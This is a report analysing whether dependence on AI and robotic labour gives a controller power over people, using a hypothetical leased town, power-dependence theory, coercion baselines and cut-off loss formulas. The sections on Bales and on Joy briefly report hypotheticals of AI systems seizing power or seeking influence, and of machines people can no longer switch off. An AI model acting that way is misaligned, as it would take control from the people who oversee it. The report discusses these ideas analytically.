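# Economic dependence on automated labour as a form of power, compared with political and military control

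## What the question asks and the terms it needs

People are economically dependent on automated labour when they rely on AI systems and robots for work that other people used to do for them, such as growing food, nursing the sick or processing pension claims. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have asked whether this dependence gives anyone power over those people, and how such power would compare with political and military control.

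In an imaginary town, driverless machines plant and harvest the fields. Nursing robots and diagnostic software do most of the clinic's work, and AI systems run the town's offices, paying benefits, issuing permits and keeping the land register. The town leases all of this from one company on a three-year contract, and every machine needs a new authorisation code from the company each month. In the past ten years, hardly anyone in the town has driven a tractor or drawn blood.

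The question is who could make these people do what. The machines have made no demands so far, but the company could double its fee at renewal and would probably get it. It could also ask for things other than money, such as water rights for a data centre or the council's silence about a death at the clinic. The council could pass a by-law against cutting off the clinic, or seize the tractors, though they would then stop at the end of the month. The national government has courts that can order the company to keep issuing codes, and soldiers if the courts fail.

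### Two claims that need separating

Worries about such a town usually mix two claims. One is that people come to depend on automated labour. The other is that owners and rulers stop depending on people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

People may depend on automated labour while its owner still needs their work, and the owner may stop needing their work without their depending on its machines. Suppose the townspeople cannot feed themselves without the leased machines, but half of them work in the only factory that makes the company's batteries. The town and the company then depend on each other. Now suppose a mining firm runs a fully automated pit beside a valley of farmers who grow their own food. The firm does not need the farmers' work, but it has no supply to withhold from them (it may still want their land, which is a different danger). The company's position is strongest when the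 town needs its machines and it does not need the town's work, because it can then threaten to leave and the town has nothing to threaten in return. The two claims also need different evidence. A survey in which most workers use an AI model every day supports the claim that people are coming to rely on AI, but it does not show whether employers need people less, since those workers are still being paid.

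In this report, *automated labour* means productive work done by AI systems and robots that people would otherwise do. The *controller* is the person, firm or state that can decide whether, for whom and on what terms that labour works. The controller need not be the owner. If a bank held title to the tractors while the company issued the codes, the company would be the controller. *Dependence* is how much one party needs what another provides, given what it could get elsewhere. If five rival lessors were ready to deliver within a week, the town would hardly depend on any one company, even though it would still need automated labour as much as before.

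*Political control* means making and applying binding rules through recognised offices, courts and officials. *Military control* means obtaining obedience through organised violence or the threat of it. One government usually has both, and people obey court orders partly because police would enforce them, but passing a by-law is still a different means of control from posting soldiers at a company's gate.

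### Power over people and power to do things

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. The political scientist Robert Dahl started in 1957 from a simpler idea, that A has power over B when A gets B to do something B would not otherwise have done. Neither definition requires weapons or political office, so withholding an authorisation code can be an exercise of power, just as deploying a regiment can, if it changes what people do.

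By Dahl's definition, an ordinary purchase is an exercise of power, because a customer who pays the marked price for a loaf gets the shopkeeper to do something the shopkeeper would not otherwise have done. The political scientist David Baldwin accepts this consequence in *Power and Social Exchange* (1978). The sociologist Peter Blau found it unacceptable because it puts a jeweller's customer in the same class as a gangster with a gun, and he kept the word "power" for threats and punishments. Baldwin replies that one can use the broad concept and still distinguish influence by reward from influence by penalty.

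In the leased town, whether renewing the lease is a reward or refusing to renew it is a penalty depends on what the townspeople take as their starting point. Baldwin notes that "your money or your life" sounds like robbery from a man with a gun and much less so from a surgeon quoting the price of an operation. He adds that expectations change over time, so hostages held for long enough may come to see being kept alive as a genuine offer. Ten years into the lease, the townspeople's expectations have probably shifted the opposite way. They treat the harvest as something they already have, and they would experience a refusal to renew as a penalty. Blau's narrow definition therefore gives no clear answer here, and the broad one is more useful. It defines *power over* someone as the ability to get them to do what they would otherwise not do. Under this definition, suppliers have power in varying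 degrees, and a baker with competitors across the street has very little.

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes this from *power to*, the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. He cares most about the capacity to build a flourishing life. People can gain one kind of power while losing the other. The lease may give the townspeople more food, shorter waits at the clinic and free afternoons, and so more power to live as they like, while also giving the company more power over them. Good living standards therefore don't prove that nobody has power over the town.

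Power over others is not bad in itself. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who sets the training and assigns the positions, with the players' consent and for the sake of their skills and careers. It would be odd to call those players disempowered. Bales reserves "domination" for illegitimate power over others, and theories differ on what makes it illegitimate. He also counts power that is never used, so the company has power over the town from the day it could get its way by threatening to stop the codes.

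### Who might hold it

Three parties could hold this power. The most obvious is the controller. The second is the state with jurisdiction, meaning the state whose laws apply to the company, its data centres or the machines in the fields. That state can therefore tell the controller what to do. A state that runs its own fleet of machines is both controller and lawmaker. The third is the AI systems themselves.

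It is also possible that nobody holds this power. Bales lists several ways AI might disempower people, and they match these answers fairly well. A group of humans might use AI to take power from everyone else. AI systems might seize power for themselves. Or AI, as its use spreads, might make the world too complex for people to understand and steer, so that they lose influence without anyone in particular gaining it.

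Whether a machine can hold power depends partly on the definition of power. Weber's definition requires an actor with a will. A harvester that works until its code expires has shown no sign of a will, and any power gained by withholding its work belongs to the people who issue the code. Dahl's later wording, which Baldwin quotes, requires only that the behaviour of some "social units" depend on the behaviour of others, and it is unclear whether an AI system is a social unit. The argument for taking machines seriously as holders of power, which Bales sets out without fully endorsing, is that some AI systems will pursue goals, and that money, access and influence help with almost any goal. Bales himself guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably.

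### Butler, Forster and Joy

The worry is much older than the technology. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life and predicted, with a good deal of irony, that humans would become to them what the horse and the dog are to humans. In his account, people needed machines for innumerable benefits, and machines needed people to feed and repair them and, above all, to build more of them. Machines would stop needing humans only when they could reproduce, and he noted that machinery already helped to make machinery.

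Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine at once. If readers answered that this was impossible, he wrote, the impossibility proved that their servitude had already begun. Later writers have often repeated this inference, but dependence alone does not establish servitude. The settlers of Christchurch could not have given up wheat either, yet wheat did not control them. People's inability to give something up shows that losing it would harm them greatly, not that anyone is using their dependence to make them do anything.

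In *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), people live alone in underground cells and depend entirely on a worldwide Machine that feeds, clothes and houses them and carries their conversations. A Central Committee nominally governs and can sentence offenders to "Homelessness", expulsion to the surface, which everyone believes to be fatal. This is a nearly pure case of power through dependence, because the Committee need only put a person outside the system that keeps them alive. The authorities also abolish respirators, the only means of visiting the surface, and hardly anyone objects.

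Yet the Committee, which has power over any single person, does not control the Machine on which everyone relies. Forster writes that the Committee announced the great changes without causing them, and that nobody alive understood the whole Machine. When the music falters and the beds fail to appear, people complain to a Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which finally admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending. Then everything stops, and the people die in the tunnels. The worst harm in the story comes from a breakdown that nobody ordered. A town's dependence can therefore put it in mortal danger even if nobody controls the town.

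*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) gave the worry its best-known modern form, although its central passage was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and learned who wrote it only after reading it. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but still thought the reasoning in the passage deserved an answer.

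The passage assumes that machines can do everything better than people, and describes two possible futures. In the first, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until the decisions are too complex for any human to take over. People never hand over power, and the machines never seize it, but "turning them off would amount to suicide". In the second, a tiny human elite keeps control and no longer needs anyone else's work, so the mass of people becomes "superfluous" to it. These futures correspond to the two claims about the leased town. Kaczynski gave no reason why a society could not face both, and a town that cannot switch its machines off may also belong to an elite that does not need the town.

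Joy also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries in a completely free market to bid up the price of matter, energy and space beyond what humans could afford. Moravec thought governments could delay this by taxing the proceeds of robot labour and using the money to support people in comfort, perhaps for a long while. The state would then distribute what the machines earn, a role it does not have in Kaczynski's version.

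### How far dependence has gone by late 2026

The available figures, nearly all of them American, measure the use of AI, which is much weaker than dependence, and most of that use is not automated labour. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of US business establishments use AI, according to the Census Bureau's regular business survey, and that 28.2% expect to be using it within six months. Current use is 2.3 percentage points above what firms had predicted half a year earlier. In computing and publishing, the share exceeds 60%. In retail, it was around 14% in May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of firms using it understates the share of people who work where it is used. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working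 paper, gives 18% of firms for the winter of 2025–26, but 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

Workers report more use than firms do. Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026, and half said they used AI at work, 13% of them daily, according to TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work*. Only about one in ten of those whose employers had adopted AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Part of the gap between surveys comes from whom they ask. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares 18% of firms with 41% of individuals using generative AI for work in late 2025, and a business owner answering a survey may well not know that staff are using it.

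AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, come closer to automated labour. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that in McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year before, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The survey also found a gap between what individual workers and their organisations gain from AI (Kelly, 2026, *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*). A firm that has gained little from AI could probably stop using it immediately with little harm, which is a rough sign that it does not yet depend on it.

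Google's usage data support the same conclusion. Richter (2026), in *AI May Not Cause Total Jobs Armageddon Afterall*, quotes Google's finding that AI is used in occupations that account for 88% of US employment, but covers only 21% of tasks in the median occupation with any use. In 3% of occupations, including software testing, it covers more than three quarters of tasks. The data exclude other companies' products, so actual use is deeper by an unknown amount. The figure closest to the case of the leased town comes from MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, which reports that just 6% of small-business workers who use AI say they automate workflows with minimal human involvement.

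An economy in which machines do most of the work is still hypothetical. People still do most jobs, and according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026), US unemployment was 4% in November 2026. There is one early sign that employers may need some people less. According to Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below that of their peers in less exposed work, mostly because firms hired fewer of them. They see no economy-wide displacement of labour, however, and Yale's Budget Lab found no relation between exposure to AI and changes in employment.

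## How being depended on gives power

If a town relies on machines leased from a company, the company's power over the town depends on what each side would lose if the lease ended. The general theory comes from *Power-Dependence Relations*, by the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962). He objected to studies that ranked the members of a community from most to least powerful, because someone who dominates one neighbour may be subservient to another. He saw power as a property of a relationship, so calling the company powerful is incomplete without specifying whom it has power over.

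### Power as the other side's dependence

One party's dependence on another, in Emerson's theory, rises with how much it wants the things the other helps it to get, and falls with how easily it could get them elsewhere. The cost of the alternative counts too, so a hospital two hours away only partly replaces the clinic in town. Power is the amount of resistance that one party could overcome in the other. He then sets power equal to dependence, in both directions:

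A's power over B = B's dependence on A

B's power over A = A's dependence on B

He did not specify how wanting something and being able to get it elsewhere combine to determine dependence, and he proposed no single unit of measurement. The equations therefore show only whether power rises or falls, not by how much. If the townspeople forget how to nurse, for example, the company's power over them grows even though the company has done nothing.

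This power can extend well beyond the thing supplied. Emerson notes that someone who depends on another person for love and respect may follow that person into crime. Similarly, the leasing company might demand silence about a death.

He also mentions experiments in which people conformed more to a group if they had invested more in it, and less if other groups accepted them. Those results fit both parts of his definition of dependence, although conformity within groups is very different from a town's dealings with its only supplier.

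### The most a supplier can demand

Economists have since put the idea in a form that allows calculation. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, model a powerful country that wants a foreign government or firm to do something costly. The powerful country has no legal authority over its target, so the target will comply only if complying is at least as good as refusing. They call this condition the *participation constraint*:

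value of complying and keeping access ≥ value of refusing and losing access

When one party threatens to cut off another, the target's *outside option* is the best it can do if the relationship ends. Power is the gap between what the target would have with full access and no costly demand, and this outside option. A demand will fail if meeting it would leave the target worse off than being cut off. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) point out in *A Framework for Geoeconomics* that foreign banks obey American sanctions even where the forbidden business is legal in their own countries, because their business with the United States is worth more to them. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's 2025 paper suggests using the same tools to study the power of large firms.

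Suppose the leased machines produce $100 million worth of goods and services a year and the company charges $20 million, which leaves the town $80 million. If the codes stopped, people would go back to old tractors and paper records and produce about $45 million. The town's *exit cost*, what it would lose by leaving, is then $35 million a year. The philosopher Frank Lovett treats exit costs as one condition of domination. The company could raise its fee to almost $55 million and the council should still sign, because the town would keep more than it could produce without the machines.

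The company does not have to take the $35 million in cash. If the council values its water rights at $12 million a year, the company could demand those rights and another $23 million. The limit depends on how much the town would lose by meeting a demand, and the company may gain far more than that. The council might lose very little by staying silent about one death, for example, while its silence could save the company's contracts with hundreds of other clinics.

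A second supplier gives the town a better alternative, which lowers the maximum price the current supplier can charge even if the town never switches. Suppose the rival would charge $22 million a year, and moving the land register and adapting the machines to local fields would cost the equivalent of another $8 million a year. The town would then save money by switching if its current supplier charged more than $30 million a year.

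| What the town could do after a cut-off | Income it would keep | Largest extra demand it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Go back to doing the work by hand | $45 million | $35 million |
| Hire a rival whose machines produce $90 million | $60 million | $20 million |
| Hire a rival whose machines produce $100 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Hire an equally good rival at the old fee, with no cost of switching | $80 million | nothing |

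These figures hold only if the rival keeps to its price. If it waits until the codes have stopped, it can charge the town almost as much as the first company could. It might also join the cut-off. Clayton and colleagues note that the United States usually presses SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, to take part in its financial sanctions. If the leasing company could similarly press its rival to join, the town's outside option would fall back to $45 million.

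The company also gains from supplying everything. If separate firms ran the fields, the clinic and the offices, and one of them left, the town could cover part of the gap by sending clerks to the fields or asking farmers to drive patients to hospital. If one company ran all three and withdrew, the town would have no spare workers to move. A threat to withdraw all three services might therefore be worth $35 million, compared with a total of $24 million for three separate threats worth $8 million each.

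Clayton and colleagues find that such joint threats can also make the target better off. Suppose the town wants to buy tractors on credit. A lender who could retaliate only by taking back the tractors would lend little. If missing a payment also meant losing the clinic's software, the town would have a stronger reason to pay, and the lender could safely lend more. The town gets more tractors, and the company can ask for something in return, worth up to as much as the town gains.

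A demand that is easy to meet can also make harder ones possible later. The company might ask each farm separately not to try out a new lessor's machines. Each farm gives up little by agreeing, but if they all agree, the new lessor has no customers and never opens. Clayton and colleagues give a similar analysis of American pressure on European firms to stop buying network equipment from China's Huawei. The technology becomes more useful as more firms adopt it, so each firm that gave it up made it less attractive to firms that the United States could not pressure directly.

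### What the supplier would lose by leaving

The company would also lose money if the lease ended. Suppose it spends $12 million a year running the town's machines, which leaves it $8 million of the fee, and could make $6 million by moving them to the next town on its waiting list. It would lose $2 million a year by leaving, so the town could win a fee cut of at most $2 million by threatening to end the lease. Emerson calls the difference between the two sides' power the *power advantage*, which here is $33 million in the company's favour.

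That advantage does not guarantee the company the highest fee it could ask for. Compared with ending the lease, keeping it is worth $35 million a year to the town and $2 million to the company. If they split the $37 million total equally, the new fee would be $36.5 million, well below the $55 million maximum set by the participation constraint. How far below that maximum the fee settles depends on who can wait longer and who makes the final offer.

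The company's power over the town depends as much on having other customers waiting as on the town having lost its skills. Emerson imagines two children who have only each other to play with and who take turns. One of them makes friends with a third child who moves into the neighbourhood. The child with two playmates now needs the old friend less and slowly comes to dominate, although the old friend wants company no more than before. A company can gain an advantage in the same way if it finds new customers or stops needing the town's workers.

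Suppose half the people in the town work in the company's only battery factory. They could earn as much elsewhere, but losing them would cost the company a further $30 million a year. The town could then extract up to $32 million from the company, and the company up to $35 million from the town, so the company's power advantage shrinks to $3 million. Blau held that mutual influence of equal strength indicates a lack of power. Emerson disagrees, and compares two casual friends with Leopold and Loeb, the Chicago students who committed a murder together in 1924. Both relationships are balanced, but Leopold and Loeb had profound control over each other. Emerson measures the closeness of a relationship by the average of the two dependences, which is $33.5 million for the company and the battery town. For a town with five interchangeable lessors, it might be $1 million.

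Baldwin uses nuclear deterrence as an example of two sides having power over each other. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the United States each influenced what the other did, and it would be strange to say that neither had power. The battery town and its company could likewise each force large concessions from the other, or ruin each other in a quarrel.

Subtracting one side's power from the other's also assumes a common unit. Baldwin sees no general way to tell who has more power if A can get B to play the piano and B can get A to rake the yard. Dollars only partly solve the problem, because losses of similar size can do very different harm. Losing $35 million would take 44% of the town's income and could mean hunger, while losing $32 million would take about 0.3% of the income of a company that earns $10 billion a year. In the 2025 model of Clayton and colleagues, an extra dollar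 is worth less to a richer country, so threatening to withdraw a given amount of aid has more force against a poorer one. By that standard, the battery town is still much weaker than the company.

The company's loss from leaving also affects whether anyone believes its threat to do so. If leaving would cost it $32 million a year, it may well back down in a quarrel over a $10 million fee increase, and the council may guess this. But Clayton and colleagues observe that a country which threatens many others has a reason to carry out even a threat that hurts itself, because the others are watching. Similarly, a company that supplies two hundred towns may accept a loss in one to keep the rest compliant. The town has only one supplier, so it cannot make up its losses from a fight in that way.

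### How the weaker side can respond

Emerson expects lopsided relationships to be unstable, because the stronger side tends to use its power and the weaker side then looks for relief. The weaker side can find some relief without correcting the imbalance, by changing its values so that giving in hurts less, which Emerson calls cost reduction. For example, a council that has signed away its river to a company may decide that the river was never much use, but it will be just as vulnerable to the company's next demand.

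Four other changes do alter the balance. They follow from the equations because each side's dependence can change with what it wants or where else it can get it.

1. The weaker side wants the goods less. The townspeople could settle for plainer food and slower permits.
2. The weaker side finds other sources. The town could attract a second lessor, or keep some people trained to farm and nurse.
3. The stronger side comes to want more from the weaker one. People often bring this about by granting status, which costs little to give and which many recipients prize. The town might become the showcase to which the company brings its buyers.
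4. The stronger side loses its alternatives. If every town that leases from the company bargained as one customer, the company could no longer replace one town with another. Emerson sees the organisation of workers as an example.

Which of these happens, if any, depends on the case, though he expects the customers of a monopoly to welcome new suppliers. Clayton and colleagues add that targets who expect a threat may start producing more at home beforehand, which weakens the threat. A town can do this only while it still has people who know the work.

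Emerson argues that authority also grows out of coalitions. A dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean ordered the lecturer to polish the dean's car, the faculty would take the lecturer's side. The group that supports an official's power therefore also limits what it can be used for. The company's power over the town has no such limit unless someone imposes one, because the dependence that makes the council pay for the harvest could also make it give up the river.

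### Whether refusing to trade is power

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that an employer has no more authority over a worker than a shopper has over a grocer, because an employer who dislikes the work can only fire the worker or sue, just as a shopper who dislikes the groceries can only stop buying them or sue. By this reasoning, a company that declines to renew a lease has no more ruled the other party than a shopper who changes shops has ruled the grocer.

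Bowles and Gintis (1993), in *A Political and Economic Case for the Democratic Enterprise*, agree that firing would be harmless in a textbook competitive market. If a job were better than the worker's next best option, other people would offer to do it on slightly worse terms until the difference disappeared. The worker would then lose nothing by being fired, so the threat of dismissal would give the employer no power.

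Such a market requires contracts that courts can enforce at no cost, but a contract cannot fully specify how hard and how carefully someone will work. If a job paid no more than the worker's next best option, she could do as she pleased. Employers therefore pay more than that and keep her on only if she performs well. She then stands to lose the difference between keeping the job and what would follow its loss, including unemployment benefits, stigma and perhaps a worse job later. Because employers generally pay above the level at which everyone would find work, some people remain unemployed and would gladly take her place.

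An employer's threat to dismiss a worker is believable, but her threat to quit unless her pay goes up is not, because she would hurt herself by leaving and the employer would hire someone else. Bowles and Gintis remark that she might even be able to burn down the factory, but she could not use that ability to get a higher wage. As evidence that losing a job leaves workers worse off, they cite unemployment and the money that firms spend on supervisors, which would be wasted if nothing could change how people work.

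The comparison with the grocer fails because a worker who is fired loses much more than a grocer who loses a customer. Each shopper is one among hundreds and pays little more than the goods cost the grocer, so he loses almost nothing when one leaves. A grocer who sold most of his stock to a single hotel would be much closer to the worker's position, and the hotel could probably get him to do much more than deliver groceries.

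Unlike this worker, the leased town gets no premium from the company to secure its effort, and it has much to lose only because its alternatives are poor. But the part of the argument about renewal applies directly. Bowles and Gintis developed it for things that one side values and no enforceable contract covers. The council's silence about a death is one of these, because no court is likely to enforce a promise to hide it. The company does not need a court, because the codes expire every month and it can watch what the council does before deciding whether to issue the next one.

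Power also depends on which side can more easily replace the other. Bowles and Gintis say that power lies on the short side of the market, the side that can trade as much as it wants at the going price while some people on the other side cannot. The company is on the short side if more towns want machines than it can supply, but the town is on the short side if several lessors have idle machines.

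### Property law and the power to withhold

The legal scholar Robert Hale argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) that an owner's power to withhold goods comes from the law. A person pays five cents for a bag of peanuts because the law forbids him to eat them without the owner's consent, and the owner can lift that prohibition or keep it in force. By this argument, a company that cuts off a town does more than stop helping, because it also keeps in force a legal prohibition on using what it owns.

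Although no law forbids eating in general, property law forbids a person who owns nothing to eat any of the food that exists. He may not farm a field either, since every field has an owner. If he has no money, he can eat only by working on terms that some owner will accept. Hale concludes that the law coerces him into wage work, with starvation as the penalty.

Workers and customers can also coerce. An employer who pays good wages for fear that the staff will leave is yielding to their pressure, and customers can apply pressure by withholding their money. Everyone's income therefore depends on how much pressure they can apply and resist. Hale argues that what economists call a worker's productivity is the loss the employer would still suffer if the worker left and the next available replacement took over. He is describing the same gap between two options, nearly forty years before Emerson's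 equations.

After a cut-off in the leased town, the expired code stops the tractors, and the law may stop a local mechanic from bypassing it. If the law allowed the bypass, the town's income after a cut-off might be $60 million instead of $45 million, and the company's power over the town would fall from $35 million to $20 million. The size of an economic power can therefore depend on laws that a legislature can change.

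Hale also distinguishes the owner's power to withhold goods, which the law creates, from the worker's power to withhold services, which is "neither created nor destroyed by the law". A nurse can stop nursing even if the law forbids it. When a machine replaces her, the ability to withhold nursing passes to whoever controls the machine, whose control rests partly on property and contract law.

### When a cut-off is a threat

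Hale accepted that his definition makes nearly all income the result of coercion, and he insisted that calling something coercive does not condemn it. Most people want a word that applies to the mugger but not the grocer. Hale considered limiting coercion to cases where someone demands payment for doing what they already have a duty to do. A driver who tells a pedestrian "pay me a thousand dollars and I will take care not to hit you" is offering to steer, which is helpful, but the offer sounds like a threat because drivers already have a duty to steer. Hale thought this test was circular. If coercion means charging people for not wronging them, one has to decide that the pressure is wrong before calling it coercive, and cannot then condemn it for being coercive.

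In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with a baseline, the normal or expected course of events. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave people worse off than the baseline, and an offer if refusing it would leave them at the baseline and accepting it would make them better off.

The "expected" course of events can mean what people predict or what morality requires. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the next beating in return for a service. This is an offer compared with the usual daily beating, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beatings at all. When the two baselines conflict, Nozick uses the one that the person facing the proposal prefers, so he counts this proposal as a threat.

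Another pair of his cases resembles the leased town. In one, an addict's regular dealer, who normally sells for money, says he will supply drugs only if the addict beats someone up. In the other, the police have arrested the regular dealer, and a stranger makes the same demand. The regular dealer threatens to withhold a supply the addict could count on, whereas the stranger offers something the addict would otherwise lack.

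Suppose the town produced $60 million a year before the company came, when people did the work themselves. Without the machines, it would now produce only $45 million, because it has sold its equipment and lost its skills. Whether "accept our demand or we stop the codes" is a threat depends on which of these two figures is used as the baseline.

| Baseline | Town's income on that baseline | What the company's demand is, if refusal leaves $45 million |
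|---|---|---|
| The lease continues on its usual terms | $80 million | A threat |
| The company never came | $60 million | A threat |
| The town as it is today, without the company | $45 million | An offer |

When the town first signed, the company was making an offer, because the town could have refused and kept the $60 million it already had. Ten years later, refusing would leave the town poorer than if it had never dealt with the company.

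Someone who thinks that owners owe nothing beyond their contracts will prefer the $45 million baseline. But this baseline awkwardly makes the company look more generous as its customers become more helpless. If the town lost still more skills and could produce only $20 million alone, the same renewal would look like a better offer.

The baseline of usual terms avoids this, but it risks treating a three-year lease as a permanent obligation. A supplier whose costs had risen could not ask for a higher fee without this counting as a threat. Usual terms can sensibly be read to include ordinary price changes at renewal, but not giving up a river or hiding a death. Demands of that kind are threats for the same reason that the regular dealer's is. Doubling the fee when costs have not changed is a harder case, which reasonable people could classify either way.

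Timing also affects whether the company's demand is a threat. If the company stops the codes halfway through the contract, it breaks a legal duty, so a demand backed by the prospect of stopping them is a threat like the driver's. Once the contract has ended, the case for calling the demand a threat has to rest on what people had come to count on or what someone morally owes them. If the sick have a right to treatment, using the clinic to win a river is a threat whatever the terms of the lease, although this leaves open whether the company or the state owes them that treatment.

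A threat also requires a demand. If the company went bankrupt, the town would still fall to $45 million, but nobody would have threatened it. When the company does make a demand, the baseline determines only whether its proposal is called a threat or an offer. The town would give up as much as $35 million a year to avoid the cut-off on any of the three baselines, so the company has power over it either way.

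## How to measure dependence on an automated supplier

The leased town could measure the company's power over it by comparing the $80 million it keeps when it uses the machines with the $45 million it would make without them. In practice, nobody knows the second figure before a cut-off. Economists estimate it from what they can observe beforehand, mainly how much buyers spend on an input, each supplier's share of sales, and how easily buyers switch suppliers.

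### Why spending understates dependence

Spending on an input is a poor measure of dependence on it, because losing the input can cost much more than people pay for it. Electricity producers' sales come to roughly 4% of US GDP, but a year without electricity would cost the country more than 4% of its output, since water pumps, refrigerators and hospital ventilators would all stop. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) points out that Walmart's sales are also about 4% of GDP. Hardly anyone would expect losing Walmart to do as much damage as losing electricity.

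The shortcut stretches a sound result too far. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that, in an efficient economy, a small change in one producer's productivity has this effect:

% change in total output = producer's sales as a share of GDP × % change in its productivity

If power stations got 1% less electricity from the same fuel and staff, GDP would fall by about 0.04%. This estimate works for small changes because firms and households keep buying electricity until the last unit is worth only what it costs. The price therefore reflects the value of the last unit, which might light an empty car park, and not the value of the units that run an operating theatre.

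When electricity supply falls a long way, users cut power to the car park first and the operating theatre last, so each further unit lost does more harm. The price rises, and if users have no good substitute, they spend more of their income on electricity while getting less of it. Baqaee and Farhi's correction to Hulten's formula uses this rise in spending. A good approximation is to replace the input's original share of GDP in the formula with the average of its shares before and after the shock.

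Suppose the productivity of electricity producers fell by 30% and electricity's share of GDP rose from 4% to 16%. Hulten's formula would put the loss at about 1.4% of GDP, and the corrected formula would put it at about 3.5%. If Walmart's productivity fell by 30%, shoppers would go elsewhere. Its share might fall to 2%, and the corrected loss would be 1.1%.

Oil sales, for example, rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980 (Baqaee 2025, *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*), so the same shock would have done four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.61%, whereas Hulten's formula gives 0.23%.

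They also find that industries tend to need one another's products, while firms within an industry tend to be replaceable. Losing one AI company might therefore do less harm than one would expect from its sales, and losing all AI systems might do far more.

### Hirschman's index

Another approach, counting suppliers, began as a way to measure power between countries. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* in 1941–42, after Germany had used trade to pressure its neighbours. According to Clayton and colleagues, he argued that differences in the size and composition of countries' trade give some of them power over others. Adam Smith had expected free trade to run in "a great number of small channels", so that nobody need worry if one closed. Hirschman doubted that free trade alone would achieve this, and advised small countries to limit the share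 of their trade they did with any one large country.

Hirschman designed an index of how concentrated a country's trade was. Most economics students now learn it as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of competition between firms, and few know that it was meant for nations, as an IMF article (2026) notes. In its usual form, it is the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares. A town with one lessor scores 1, one that splits its business equally between two scores 0.5, and one with ten equal lessors scores 0.1.

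The index measures concentration, but not how much the input matters or how easily another supplier could take over. A town that buys all its paper clips from one shop scores 1, and so does a town that gets all its nursing from one company.

### The loss from a cut-off

A better measure requires the *elasticity of substitution* (σ, or sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another in production. If σ is 3 and one supplier's price rises 1% relative to a rival's, buyers reduce their use of its machines by about 3% relative to the rival's.

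Suppose that buyers combine machines from several suppliers, and that σ between any two suppliers is constant and greater than 1. Suppose also that buyers always spend the same share of their total budget, α (alpha), on automated labour, however expensive it becomes. This is a Cobb-Douglas assumption, equivalent to an elasticity of exactly 1 between automated labour and everything else. One supplier, with a share ω (omega) of the spending on automated labour, then cuts off all buyers.

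1. At first, buyers have only what they were already getting from the other suppliers. The effective amount of automated labour falls to (1−ω)^(σ/(σ−1)) of its old level. If the supplier had half the market and σ is 3, this is 35%. The amount falls by more than half because the suppliers' machines are good at somewhat different things.
2. Buyers then spend the money they have saved on the remaining suppliers. If prices do not change, they can buy 1/(1−ω) times as much from each, which here means twice as much. The effective amount recovers to (1−ω)^(1/(σ−1)), or 71%.
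3. Automated labour is only one input, and buyers use as much of the others as before. Under the Cobb-Douglas assumption, total output changes by the effective amount of automated labour raised to the power α.

Output after the cut-off is therefore this fraction of its former level:

(1−ω)^(α/(σ−1))

If automated labour takes a fifth of all spending (α = 0.2) and σ is 3, the exponent is 0.1. The last column of the table gives the loss at step 1, before buyers can move their money.

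| Supplier's share of automated labour | How much the other suppliers must grow | Loss of output after buyers switch | Loss of output before they can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1% | 3% |
| 50% | 2 times | 7% | 19% |
| 85% | 6.7 times | 17% | 43% |
| 95% | 20 times | 26% | 59% |
| 99% | 100 times | 37% | 75% |

By the participation constraint, these losses are also the most that the supplier could demand.

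The formula is a simple case of the measure of US and Chinese power over other countries in Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026). If the target has no domestic alternative, their measure equals the logarithm of the loss in the cut-off formula, multiplied by β/(1−β). They set β, which describes returns to scale, at 0.8, so the multiplier is 4. The result is larger because they measure lost profits, which are a fifth of income in their model. As a share of income, a small loss is about 0.8 of the figure in the table.

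The two estimates differ more when losses are large. For a supplier with 95% of the market, their version gives a 70% fall in profits, or 14% of income, while the cut-off formula gives a loss of 26% of output. They assume that a foreign power cannot reduce what a country's own workers and land earn. That may be reasonable for a trade embargo, but it is doubtful for a cut-off that leaves a town's nurses without working equipment.

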